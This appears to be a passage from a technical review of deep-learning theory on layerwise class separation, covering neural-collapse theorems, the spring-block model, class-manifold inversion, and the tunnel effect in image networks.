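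| The network as a whole is the minimum-norm fit, Y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where Y contains the labels. | When there are more dimensions than images, infinitely many other matrices fit the labels, and they needn't stretch the class directions by about √n. |
| The hidden layers are balanced, and the last hidden layer and the classifier are balanced to within δ. | One layer could do nearly all the compressing and the others none, with the same output. |
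| The weights are nearly low-rank: all but 2K singular values of each hidden layer lie between ε − ρ and ε, where ρ is small and ε is at most n^(1/(2L))/4. | Directions shrink at different rates, and the slowest eventually dominates. |

The last problem occurs in the toy network. If half the within-class scatter lies in directions multiplied by 0.9 and half in directions multiplied by 0.5, the first layer multiplies the total scatter by 0.53, but this factor rises towards 0.81 in later layers.

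Even under these assumptions, the theorem gives only a range for the factor. With three classes and ten images per class in a 6-layer network, the range is 0.64 to 1.57 times ε²/n^(1/L), not counting a further correction that vanishes as n grows. The rate could therefore vary somewhat from layer to layer. The bounds don't apply with three or fewer images per class.

Wang and colleagues can derive the three assumptions about the weights only when the images are exactly orthonormal and equal in number to the dimensions, the weights start as ξ times an orthogonal matrix (padded with zeros for the classifier), and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit. Then ε = ξ and δ = ξ²√(d − K). But the theorem also requires δ to be no more than about 0.0015 for the 6-layer network above, so ξ would have to be below about 0.017. Wang and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 6-layer networks trained with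 ξ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Even with ξ = 0.1, δ is at least 0.052, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these networks. The measured trace ratios still stayed between their theoretical bounds in all three cases, so the conditions seem much stricter than necessary.

A companion result concerns how far apart the class means point. Wang and colleagues define discrimination as one minus the largest cosine between two class means, and they prove that after layer l it is at least

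1 − 32(θ + 4δ)(2 − (l + 1)/L),

minus a term that vanishes as n grows. They describe this as discrimination increasing at a linear rate. What increases linearly, however, is a lower bound, and the theorem would still hold if discrimination were constant. The bound is also negative at every layer unless θ + 4δ is below about 1/32, and discrimination can't be negative anyway. There is little left to discriminate in any case. The assumption about the inputs already keeps the cosine between any two class means below about 1/7, and it is exactly zero for orthonormal images. In their experiments, discrimination did rise steadily in linear networks and approximately so in nonlinear ones.

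The assumption about the inputs also makes every pair of images equally similar, so two cats are no more alike than a cat and a lorry, and the theorem applies equally to randomly assigned labels. The theorem describes compression of the training images and does not imply that new images will be compressed too.

Wang and colleagues argue that the theory is still relevant to ordinary networks because linear layers can serve the same function as the deeper layers of those networks. They trained two 8-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with only ReLU layers and one with three ReLU layers followed by five linear layers. In both, linear probes classified the training images almost perfectly after the first few layers, and the later layers compressed the classes. In another experiment, they started with two ReLU layers and added either linear or ReLU layers, up to a total of nine. Test accuracy improved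 with depth in both cases.

The linear layers of these hybrids lowered the trace ratio at a roughly constant rate, which was about the same in networks of different depths. This differs from He and Su's results for D, where each layer of a deeper network contributed less. The theorem can't explain the hybrids directly, though, because the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images and the hybrid layers in the first experiment have width 1,024, far too few dimensions for the representations to be nearly orthonormal.

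### Depth divided by width

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, from October 2026, derives a constant rate without assuming anything about the trained weights. It treats training as Bayesian inference, in which the weights start with a Gaussian distribution and the training labels make some representations more probable than others. It calculates the trace ratio from only the labels and each layer's kernel, a table of the inner products between the representations of every pair of training images.

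The main assumption is that the input kernel contains only three different numbers: a for an image with itself, b for two images of the same class and c for two images of different classes. The trace ratio is then

K(n − 1)λ_W / ((K − 1)λ_B), with λ_W = a − b and λ_B = a − b + n(b − c).

Each layer multiplies λ_W by some factor in the forward direction. In the theory's equations, a companion quantity that carries the influence of the labels back from the output is multiplied by the same factor in the backward direction, so the product of the two quantities is the same at every layer. The factor for λ_W consists of a scale shared with λ_B, multiplied by a part that depends only on this product. That part is therefore a constant, t_W. The same argument gives a constant t_B for λ_B. The shared scale cancels in the trace ratio, so each layer multiplies the ratio by t_W/t_B.

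For a network with L hidden layers of width N, and labels with very little noise, the factors are

t_W = 1 − K/N and t_B = 1 + (r − K)/N,

where r is a positive number that depends on the data and the network. Each layer lowers the trace ratio by a fraction of about r/N, so after L layers about e^(−rL/N) of it remains. In very wide networks, r itself depends on depth and width only through L/N. To leading order, the total compression is therefore a function of depth divided by width.

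In an example with five classes of ten images each, the inputs are scaled so that λ_B = 1 and the weights preserve this scale on average. Sixteen layers of width 256 lower the trace ratio to about 60% of its initial value, and 32 layers lower it to about 40%. If the width is 512, 32 layers lower it to about 60%.

In the 16-layer network, each layer removes only about 3% of the trace ratio, compared with 94% in the example from Wang and colleagues' theorem. The difference comes largely from the initial weights. Wang and colleagues start with small weights, so a layer nearly erases any direction that training doesn't strengthen. In the Bayesian theory, the random weights roughly preserve the size of every direction, and learning only adds a correction of order 1/N. The rate is constant in both results, but it depends on different quantities, and width doesn't appear in Wang and colleagues'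 rate.

Real data satisfy the three-number kernel assumption only approximately, if at all. The assumption also makes the class means evenly spaced from the start, so the theory can describe only how the classes tighten. In 16-layer networks trained with a noisy form of gradient descent on four classes of random Gaussian data, the classes tightened more slowly than predicted in the first few layers, then at the predicted rate. The theory was less accurate for a three-layer nonlinear network on data with a different kernel, where the classes collapsed more strongly in the deeper layers than it predicted.

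### Why these proofs do not establish He and Su's law

These theorems are about the trace ratio, whereas He and Su measured D, which ignores scatter outside the class directions. In the toy network, the trace ratio is therefore multiplied by 0.81 at every layer while D doesn't change.

The problem is worse in the cases that the theorems describe exactly. Suppose class one has images at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and class two has images at (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The line between the class means runs in the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), and the two images of each class have the same position along it, so D is zero at the input even though the trace ratio is 2. D is zero for any number of exactly orthonormal images, because the differences between images of one class are perpendicular to all the class means. D is also zero at every layer in the Bayesian theory with a three-number kernel,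 so these layers can lower the trace ratio geometrically but cannot lower D.

Although He and Su say that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, a linear layer can lower it when images of the same class differ in a direction that isn't perpendicular to the line between the class means. For example, suppose the two images of class one are at (1, 0) and (1, 2), those of class two are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), and each layer multiplies the second coordinate by 0.9. D falls from 0.25 to 0.20 after one layer and to 0.012 after ten, while the trace ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.11 over the ten layers. D doesn't fall at a constant rate here, because the factor by which each layer multiplies it starts at 0.80 and approaches 0.66.

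A theorem about D in linear networks may therefore be possible, but its inputs would have to overlap in this way, which orthogonal inputs can't. Its setting would still differ from that of the original law. He and Su's standard experiment uses 1,000 images of 100 pixels each, so the inputs can't be nearly orthonormal, and its networks use ReLU and batch normalization. The existing proofs show that training can produce a constant rate of compression in the trace ratio, but they don't show this for D.

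### Collapse in every layer with two classes

Proofs for nonlinear networks usually simplify a different part of the problem. Instead of working out what the early layers can compute, theorists treat their output as a set of free variables, as if the network could place each training image wherever it liked. In the deep unconstrained features model, L fully connected layers with ReLU between them receive these free features, H₁. The features and weights together minimise

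(squared error on the labels)/(2 × number of images) + ½ Σ λ_l ‖W_l‖² + ½ λ_H ‖H₁‖²,

where the λs set the strength of the penalties on large weights and features.

In *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023) proved that with two classes of equal size, the best solution has no variation within classes at any layer, for a network of any depth. After the first ReLU, the two class means are also equally long and perpendicular, which is the largest possible angle between vectors without negative entries. Earlier proofs covered only linear layers or two nonlinear ones, and the two-layer proof needed an extra assumption. The only exception to the new result is when the penalties are so strong that the best solution sets everything to zero. With three layers, this happens when n × λ_H × λ₁ × λ₂ × λ₃ exceeds about 0.00034.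 The product was about 3 × 10⁻¹² in the paper's three-layer experiments.

The proof first takes one image per class, so that each layer has two representations and their matrix has two singular values. To turn singular values s₁ and s₂ into s₁′ and s₂′, a layer needs squared weights that sum to at least

(s₁′/s₁)² + (s₂′/s₂)².

The error on the labels also splits into one part for each singular value, so the whole problem is two copies of the same smaller problem. Unless the penalties are too strong, the smaller problem has a single best solution, so the two singular values must be equal at every layer. This makes the two representations perpendicular and equally long.

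With several images per class, the objective is a sum over images, so in an optimal solution every image of a class must contribute the same amount. If two of them had different features, copying either one's features to the whole class would give two different optimal solutions with the same weights. Súkeník and colleagues show that the best features for those weights are unique, so all images of a class must have the same features.

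Gradient descent found the predicted solution in practice. In models with three and six layers of width 64, trained from random weights, collapse appeared in every layer, and it appeared sooner in the layers nearest the output. The final loss matched the theoretical minimum.

### Fewer directions than classes

The result doesn't extend to problems with many classes. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) constructed a better solution for three layers with at least ten classes, and for four or more layers with at least six. In experiments, they found better solutions with as few as seven classes for three layers, and as few as three classes for four or more layers.

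Full collapse loses because of the penalty on the weights. If a representation with singular values s₁, s₂, … comes out of a stack of L matrices, counting the free features as one of them, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + ….

With L = 10, a singular value of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, and a singular value of 4 adds only 1.32. The penalty therefore depends mainly on how many directions the representation uses, not on the size of the singular values. Deep collapse incurs a large penalty because it uses K perpendicular directions, one for each class, at every layer.

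In the lower-loss solution, classes share directions. Ten classes need only five directions in the intermediate layers, because five coordinates form ten pairs and each class can have a different pair. A class's mean has equal positive entries in its two coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The means of two classes are 60° apart if the classes share a coordinate and perpendicular if they don't, so the means are no longer evenly spaced.

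The last ReLU restores the missing directions. Before it, each unit weights two of the five coordinates by −1 and the other three by +1. Up to scale, the unit's value is −2 for the class that has both of those two coordinates, 0 for the six classes that have one of them, and 2 for the three that have neither. ReLU sets the −2 to zero. With one such unit for each pair of coordinates, the ten class means become linearly independent, so the final layer can fit all the labels.

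The advantage of this solution grows with the number of classes. For K classes and L layers, the ratio of its loss to that of full collapse is at most proportional to K^((3−L)/(2(L+1))), as long as the loss of full collapse stays below a fixed level. With nine layers, this bound scales as K^(−0.3), which falls by a factor of four as the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000.

The classes are still linearly separable in the five-direction layers. The sum of a class's own two coordinates is larger for that class than for any other, so a single flat boundary can separate it from the rest. All images in a class also share the same representation in this solution, and Súkeník and colleagues prove that complete collapse within classes is still optimal in the last hidden layer for any number of classes. The even spacing of the class means is no longer optimal.

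In their experiments, which included MNIST and CIFAR-10, strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers favoured solutions with few directions. With weaker weight decay, lower learning rates or wider layers, gradient descent often ended in full collapse even though a better solution existed. Full collapse in several layers may therefore result from the path that training takes. This fits the experiments of Rangamani and colleagues, who had to look for training settings that produced intermediate collapse.

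The conclusion may also depend on the architecture. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for networks with skip connections. One plausible reason is that a skip connection carries every direction forward without using any weights, so keeping K directions through many layers adds little to the regularization penalty. The paper's experiments measured collapse in the last layer, so they don't show how quickly the classes separate across the earlier layers.

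### What free features leave out

The unconstrained features model contains no images, so its best solution is the same whether the classes are easy or hard to tell apart and whether the labels are correct or random. Galanti and colleagues found that real networks separate the classes at a later layer when they fit random labels. A model without inputs can't reproduce this effect or predict anything about test images.

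It also has no gradual separation. In the optimal solution for two classes, the within-class variation is zero from the first modelled layer onward, so there is no rate of decrease to compare with He and Su's law. Wang and colleagues object that this is far from what happens in real networks, where the classes tighten progressively. Their own theorem keeps the inputs but applies only to networks without activation functions.

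Súkeník and colleagues tested whether a real network can produce the features assumed in the model. They trained a three-layer model with free features to full collapse, then replaced the features with the output of an untrained ResNet20. They kept the three layers' weights fixed and trained the ResNet20 on two classes of CIFAR-10. The collapse disappeared after the replacement but returned in all three layers during training, so the ResNet20 was flexible enough to produce the required features for its training images. But the fixed weights came from a collapsed solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ResNet20 would have learned such features if all the layers had been trained together.

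## The spring-block model of unequal separation across layers

He and Su's law describes networks in which every layer reduces the overlap between classes by about the same factor. In many other networks, most of the reduction happens in either the first layers or the last ones. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić try to explain this in *A spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) with a mechanical model, a row of blocks joined by springs and dragged over a rough surface. Friction represents the network's nonlinearity, and random shaking represents the noise in its training.

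They describe each network by its load curve, which plots the logarithm of the trace ratio against the layer number. Write Tₗ for this logarithm after layer l, and T₀ for its value at the input. The contribution of layer l is then

dₗ = Tₗ₋₁ − Tₗ.

A falling load curve can be concave, straight or convex. Three layers could lower T from 6 to 0 in any of these ways:

| Shape of load curve | Contributions of the three layers | T, from the input to the last layer |
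|---|---|---|
| Concave (deep layers contribute more) | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 3, 0 |
| Straight | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| Convex (shallow layers contribute more) | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 3, 1, 0 |

A straight load curve isn't quite the pattern in He and Su's law, which uses D instead of the trace ratio.

### Noise and nonlinearity

Shi and colleagues trained networks of width 100 on 2,560 MNIST images, with ten runs for each setting. They controlled the nonlinearity through the slope of the LeakyReLU activation function, which multiplies negative numbers by that slope and leaves positive ones unchanged. A slope of 0 gives ordinary ReLU, and a slope of 1 makes the network linear.

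The experiments varied the noise by corrupting the images or labels, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches, or increasing dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Smaller batches make training noisier because each step depends on fewer images, and a higher learning rate magnifies the effect of this randomness.

The results form a phase diagram, with nonlinearity on one axis and noise on the other. Strongly nonlinear networks with little noise had concave load curves, so their deep layers contributed most. More noise straightened the curves, and still more made them convex. Different sources of noise, such as corrupted labels and dropout, had similar effects even though they have little in common beyond making training more random. This similarity is the best reason to treat them as a single quantity.

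The CIFAR-10 results broadly agreed with the MNIST results, but on larger datasets some load curves were wavy and fit none of the three shapes.

### Blocks, springs and friction

In the model, seven blocks sit in a row on a table. A spring connects the first block to a wall, and another connects each later block to the one before it. Someone pulls the last block to a set distance from the wall and holds it there. The wall represents the input and the last block the final hidden layer. The stretch of spring l is the contribution dₗ, so the distance from the wall to the last block is the total reduction in T.

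If all the springs have stiffness k, the tension in spring l is k dₗ. Each block except the last has a spring on either side. Spring l pulls block l back towards the wall and spring l + 1 pulls it outwards, so the net outward force is

Fₗ = k(dₗ₊₁ − dₗ).

Because of friction, a block slides outwards only if the outward force on it exceeds μ→, and inwards only if the inward force exceeds μ←. The model ignores inertia, so a block stops as soon as the force no longer exceeds the friction.

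Without noise, pulling the last block first stretches only the last spring. Once the tension in that spring exceeds μ→, the next block starts to slide and stretches the spring behind it, and so on towards the wall. When the pulling stops, each block that has moved comes to rest where the net force on it just equals the friction:

k(dₗ₊₁ − dₗ) = μ→, so dₗ₊₁ − dₗ = μ→/k.

Friction at each block takes up part of the pull, so less of it reaches the springs near the wall, and each spring from the wall outward is stretched more than the one before it. In the network, the deep layers contribute most to separation and the load curve is concave.

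Now add a random force that pushes each block outwards half the time and inwards half the time, strongly enough to overcome friction in both directions. While the block slides outwards, friction pushes it back with force μ→, and while it slides inwards, friction pushes it outwards with force μ←. The random force averages to zero, but the friction averages to an outward force of (μ← − μ→)/2. The block stays in place on average only if the springs cancel this force:

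k(dₗ₊₁ − dₗ) + (μ← − μ→)/2 = 0, so dₗ₊₁ − dₗ = (μ→ − μ←)/2k.

Shi and colleagues assume that μ← is larger than μ→. The difference is then negative, so the springs near the wall are stretched most and the load curve is convex. With k = 1, μ→ = 0.1 and μ← = 0.2, the difference between neighbouring springs is +0.1 without noise and −0.05 with strong noise. If the seven springs have a total stretch of 7, the individual stretches are:

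| Spring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Strong noise | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Using natural logarithms, the first layer multiplies the trace ratio by 0.50 without noise, and the last layer multiplies it by 0.27. With strong noise, the first layer multiplies it by 0.32 and the last by 0.43.

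Suppose the random force is always either +A or −A and switches so quickly that the blocks barely move between switches. A block then stops sliding outwards when the springs' force on it has dropped to μ→ − A, so neighbouring springs differ by 0.1 − A. This difference shrinks as the noise increases and reaches zero at A = 0.1, where the load curve is straight. Above A = 0.1 the curve is convex, and the difference settles at −0.05 once A reaches 0.15. Doubling both frictions doubles the noise needed for a straight curve. By analogy, a more nonlinear network should need noisier training to divide the separation evenly across its layers.

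The noise-free formula holds only if every block moves. In this example, the first spring stretches only when the total stretch exceeds 2.1. With a total stretch of 1, the last four springs stretch by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first three don't stretch. In the corresponding network, the first three layers would contribute nothing and the next four would contribute increasing amounts.

A folding ruler with friction in its hinges behaves in much the same way. According to *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* (Morsch, 2025), an article from the University of Basel, a slow, steady pull opens some sections and leaves the rest largely closed, while a fast pull with a little shaking opens them all evenly. The article compares the slow pull to a network that separates the classes mainly in its shallow layers. This is the wrong way round for the spring-block model, where the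 springs nearest the pulled end stretch most and represent the deep layers.

### How much the analogy explains

The model's main achievement is to explain, with the same few quantities, both why deep layers sometimes contribute more to separation and why shallow layers sometimes do. More noise turns one pattern into the other. The model also gives a sensible result for linear networks, which correspond to zero friction. The springs then stretch equally whatever the noise, which is consistent with the constant rates that Wang and colleagues derived for the trace ratio.

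The model explains why noise straightens a concave load curve more convincingly than why it eventually makes the curve convex, because the convex shape depends on the assumption that μ← is larger than μ→. If the two frictions were equal, strong noise would make the curve straight, and adding more noise would not make it convex.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of deep learning should be quantitative but give up detail for the sake of insight. The spring-block model clearly gives up detail. It is quantitative once someone has chosen k, the frictions and the strength of the noise, but it provides no way to calculate these from a LeakyReLU slope or a dropout rate. In practice, it predicts the direction in which to change the noise. More noise should straighten a concave load curve, and less noise should straighten a convex one. Morsch suggests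 that such models could eventually replace trial and error in choosing training settings, but this would also require knowing how much noise to add.

The wavy curves are a more direct problem for the model. If every spring has the same stiffness and every block has the same friction and noise, the stretch only increases or only decreases from one spring to the next, so the load curve can't bend both ways. Giving each block its own friction could reproduce a wavy curve, but the model could then fit almost any curve and would predict very little.

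Rangamani and Unal raise a different objection, that the model doesn't explain why representations and weights come to use only a few directions, which they consider crucial to performance on new data. They accept that it can describe data separation and help in understanding the training settings. The model can't explain this use of few directions because it reduces each layer to a single number. Two layers with the same trace ratio have the same position in the chain, even if one spreads its within-class variation over 100 directions and the other over two.

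The most important untested case is language. Morsch reported in July 2025 that the Basel group planned to apply the method to large language models soon.

### Straight curves and test accuracy

Shi and colleagues found that the networks with the highest test accuracy on MNIST tended to have straight load curves. Their evidence covers many combinations of noise and nonlinearity, so it is broader than He and Su's comparison of one ordinary network with one trained in two frozen halves. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the networks with the best accuracy had slightly concave curves.

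The experiments don't establish Dokmanić's claim, in Morsch's article, that an equal distribution of separation between the layers "increases the performance of networks". Dropout, learning rate and batch size can all affect test accuracy for reasons unrelated to the load curve, and setting any of them too low or too high usually reduces accuracy. If a moderate amount of noise both straightens the curve and improves accuracy, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other. A better test would change the shape of the curve while keeping the noise and nonlinearity fixed, for example by adding a term to the loss that rewards equal contributions.

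The caption of the phase diagram and the description of the set-up are inconsistent about whether the load curves were measured on training or test images. This matters because a straight curve on test images would be evidence of how the network handles new data, while part of a curve on training images could reflect memorisation, as in Waagen and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels.

The straight curve is special in one mechanical respect: for a given total stretch, equally stretched springs store the least elastic energy (½k times the sum of the squared stretches). In the example above, the energy is 3.50 for equal stretches, 3.64 for the noise-free chain and about 3.54 for the chain with strong noise. But nothing in a chain of springs corresponds to a new image, so the model can't explain why a network with low "energy" should classify new images better.

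### Classes that spread out again during training

The load curve of a trained network shows how much of the separation each layer contributes, but not how much total separation is desirable. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that too much separation can hurt performance on new data.

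They trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 8,192 MNIST images. Throughout training, they rescaled each hidden representation to length 1 and measured the radius of each class, R₊ and R₋, and the distance Δ between the class means. The squared radius is the variance within the class, so for two classes of equal size the trace ratio of the rescaled representations is

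2(R₊² + R₋²)/Δ².

At first the radii shrank and the distance grew, as expected. After about 30 to 40 epochs, the classes slowly began to spread out and move closer together, though they remained better separated than before training. Ciceri and colleagues call this reversal the inversion. The training error kept falling during the inversion, so the network was classifying more images correctly while the trace ratio got worse.

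Ciceri and colleagues attribute the inversion to about 800 images, or "stragglers", that the network still misclassified when it happened. The stragglers tended to lie far from the centre of their class, and to classify them correctly, the network has to cluster the other images less tightly. Two networks with different random starts shared about 85% of their stragglers, compared with 9% for random sets of the same size. When Ciceri and colleagues removed the stragglers and trained again, the inversion disappeared and the classes kept tightening. The inversion also disappeared when they gave the images random labels.

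The inversion also occurs in linear networks, so friction can't explain it. In four-layer networks, the training error at the inversion was about 10.0% without a nonlinear activation function and 9.8% with the usual one, tanh. The original network had only one hidden layer, so its inversion can't mean that other hidden layers were taking over the work.

Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, extended the experiment to all ten MNIST digits with 100 fully connected networks. The inversion came at different times for different digits, earliest for digit 1, and in rare cases they saw no clear inversion.

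The evidence that tighter classes hurt performance comes mainly from removing the stragglers, which raised the test error by much more than removing the same number of random images. But this also removed the hardest examples from the training set, so the tighter classes may not have caused the higher error. Pukowski and Lu's results suggest that the missing examples did. On MNIST, networks trained only on easy images classified 14% to 19% of the hard test images correctly, and adding hard images to the training set mostly improved accuracy on other hard images. But when Ciceri and colleagues added enough random noise to the test images, networks trained without stragglers made fewer errors than those trained on the full set.

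Ciceri and colleagues measured only the first hidden layer, even in deeper networks, and say that layers closer to the output behave differently. Their results therefore don't conflict with the link between straight load curves and accuracy. A network could reduce the separation in its first layer late in training and still finish with all layers contributing equally.

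## Image models whose later layers transfer worse

Most of the probes described so far tested a network on its own training task. On other tasks, probes on later layers can do worse than probes on earlier ones. Suppose someone trains a network to tell animals from vehicles and then uses its representations to tell cats from dogs. For the original task, the difference between cats and dogs is variation within a class, so a network that tightens its classes may also shrink that difference. In the extreme case, one coordinate separates animals from vehicles, another separates cats from dogs, and a layer keeps only the first. A probe on that layer can still separate animals from vehicles, but a probe for cats and dogs does no better than chance.

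### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on 32 × 32 pixel images. One of the datasets, CINIC-10, combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. Linear probes for the training classes improved quickly over the first layers, which the paper calls the extractor, and only slightly over the remaining layers, which it calls the tunnel. The tunnel begins where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% by a stricter criterion.

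| Network | Training data | Layer that reaches 95% | Layer that reaches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In the fully connected network and the VGGs, the two criteria place the boundary at nearly the same layer, so it is fairly sharp. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 they are nine layers apart, which suggests a gradual change. Under the 95% criterion, probe accuracy can still rise inside the tunnel. If the final accuracy is 90%, the tunnel starts where a probe reaches 85.5%.

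Inside VGG-19's tunnel, the representations of each class moved closer to their centre and the centres moved apart, as in intermediate collapse. Masarczyk and colleagues also measured the numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary noticeably. The rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10, in the fully connected network and VGG-19. It stayed higher in ResNet-34, with a spike at layer 29, where the second-to-last group of blocks ends.

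To test transfer, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were frozen and new probes were fitted to ten classes from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-10. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank of the representations. VGG-19 and ResNet-34 showed a similar decline on several other datasets, apart from a brief recovery at layer 29 of ResNet-34. The decline was smallest on STL-10, where nine of the ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

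In another experiment, they trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, after which the network had largely forgotten the first five. A new linear classifier for the first five reached 74.4% accuracy on the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when the representations also passed through a tunnel, even though they had taken this tunnel from the network as it was before the second round of training.

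Numerical rank can fall in the tunnel without information being destroyed. A direction stops counting towards the rank when its variance drops below a thousandth of the largest, so its standard deviation can still be about 3% of the largest. In principle, a linear probe can scale such a direction back up, but Masarczyk and colleagues trained their probes for only 30 epochs, which may not be long enough to find every faint direction. ReLU can remove information more permanently, since a unit that outputs zero for both cats and dogs no longer distinguishes them.

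Extra depth seems to lengthen only the tunnel. In fully connected networks of several depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, which agrees with Galanti and colleagues' finding that effective depth hardly changes as a network gets deeper. Training on more classes made the tunnel begin at a later layer. In one set of runs with VGG-19, it began at layer 6 with three CIFAR-10 classes, at layer 7 with all ten, and at layer 9 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on unfamiliar data also began to fall at a later layer. This makes sense if the tunnel mainly removes distinctions that the training task doesn't require, because a task with more classes requires more distinctions.

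The tunnel formed early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers dropped close to the number of classes within the first 75 steps, and their weights then changed much less than those of the extractor. Even so, resetting the deeper layers to their initial weights badly reduced accuracy. The fixed weights in Rangamani and colleagues' experiment left the representation almost unchanged, but random initial weights do not.

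### When the tunnel appears

Those networks all learned from tiny images, and most had only ten classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested a wider range of conditions. They trained 64 networks, including small vision transformers. Of these, 52 learned 100 ImageNet classes (a set called ImageNet-100) and the rest learned CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then fitted probes at every layer for eight other datasets and measured the strength of the tunnel as

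share retained = 100 × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (accuracy at the best layer).

A network with no tunnel retains 100%.

This definition depends on accuracy on the new data, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues located the tunnel by accuracy on the training classes. The two can give different results. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32 × 32 images, average accuracy on the new datasets fell from layer 9, while accuracy on the training classes was still improving and didn't reach 95% of its final value until layer 14.

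The loss in accuracy can be very large. The table shows four of the eight datasets for a VGG of this kind, trained without augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). The best-layer accuracies can be calculated from the other two columns.

| New dataset | Best layer | Last hidden layer | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten common objects and animals) | 72% | 60% | 84% |
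| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 28% | 48% |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 54% | 15% | 28% |
| Aircraft (100 types) | 26% | 4% | 15% |

Transfer to STL-10 again declined least. Its images come from ImageNet, so they resemble the training data, and its ten classes are easy to tell apart. The aircraft and flower datasets require finer distinctions, most of which are probably of little use for classifying ImageNet-100.

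Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80% and only four retained at least 95%. Several choices made a clear difference:

| Comparison | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation → with augmentation | 64% → 78% |
| VGG on 32 × 32 images, pooling at all five stages → no pooling at the first two | 65% → 84% |
| 11-layer VGG → 17-layer VGG | 89% → 69% |
| 11-layer VGG → ResNet-34 | 87% → 63% |

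Harun and colleagues use the last comparison to study the number of parameters per training image, but the two networks also differ in depth and design. In a statistical analysis of all the networks, that ratio had only a minor effect, although Masarczyk and colleagues had considered it the main cause of the tunnel. The number of training classes had the largest effect on the share retained. When Harun and colleagues divided 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel was much weaker with more classes. Adding images per class had relatively little effect.

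They also conclude that higher resolution weakens the tunnel, but the effect was small overall and depended on the network. Without augmentation, increasing the image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 raised the share retained from 41% to 81% in ResNet-18 but lowered it from 95% to 64% in a small vision transformer.

On flowers, larger images raised accuracy at the transformer's best layer from about 41% to 65% but lowered accuracy at its last hidden layer from 39% to 26%. The larger images gave the network better features, but the later layers didn't preserve them. With augmentation, the last hidden layer of the high-resolution transformer reached 61%. The low-resolution transformer retained nearly all of its best layer's accuracy, but that accuracy was only about 41%, so a high share retained doesn't necessarily mean that a network's features are good.

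Harun and colleagues then tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Six had no tunnel, and two had weak ones. Those two were both versions of ResNet-50, one trained with labels and one without. Alain and Bengio had probed the same design, and their probe error on the ImageNet classes fell at almost every block.

Under the hypothesis they revised in light of these results, the layer at which the extractor ends depends on the diversity of the training data, and with enough diversity there is no tunnel. They think intermediate collapse probably causes the loss. To illustrate this, they plotted the representations of low- and high-resolution 11-layer VGGs in two dimensions. The classes formed increasingly tight clusters in the last layers of the low-resolution network, but not in those of the high-resolution one.

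Harun and colleagues also found that the tunnel can be essential to a network's accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained VGG-19 on two sets of five classes, one after the other, and swapped the tunnels from before and after the second set. Accuracy on the first set barely changed (92.0% with the original tunnel and 92.5% with the later one). When Harun and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first set dropped from 64.0% to 37.6% at low resolution, and from 74.4% to 54.3% at high resolution. This may be because almost any tunnel preserves the few directions a classifier needs for five classes, but is less likely to preserve those needed for 50.

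### Image transformers that peak in the middle

Apart from a few ImageNet networks trained without labels, all the networks so far were trained on some form of image classification. If the later layers adapt to the training task, the effect should be stronger when that task has little to do with classes. An early example of such a task is the training of iGPT, a transformer that generates images. In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained it to predict the pixels of low-resolution ImageNet images in sequence, without labels or built-in knowledge of the images' two-dimensional layout.

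A linear probe on iGPT's representations classified CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy, better than a Wide ResNet trained with labels. Training the whole network further on the new task (fine-tuning) raised this to 99.0%. bitshots' *image gpt*, a blog post about the model, reports that the probe worked best on the middle layer. A plausible explanation is that recognising a dog helps to predict the next pixel, but the output has to be a colour. The last layers would then turn general knowledge about the image into a local prediction, making the class harder to read.

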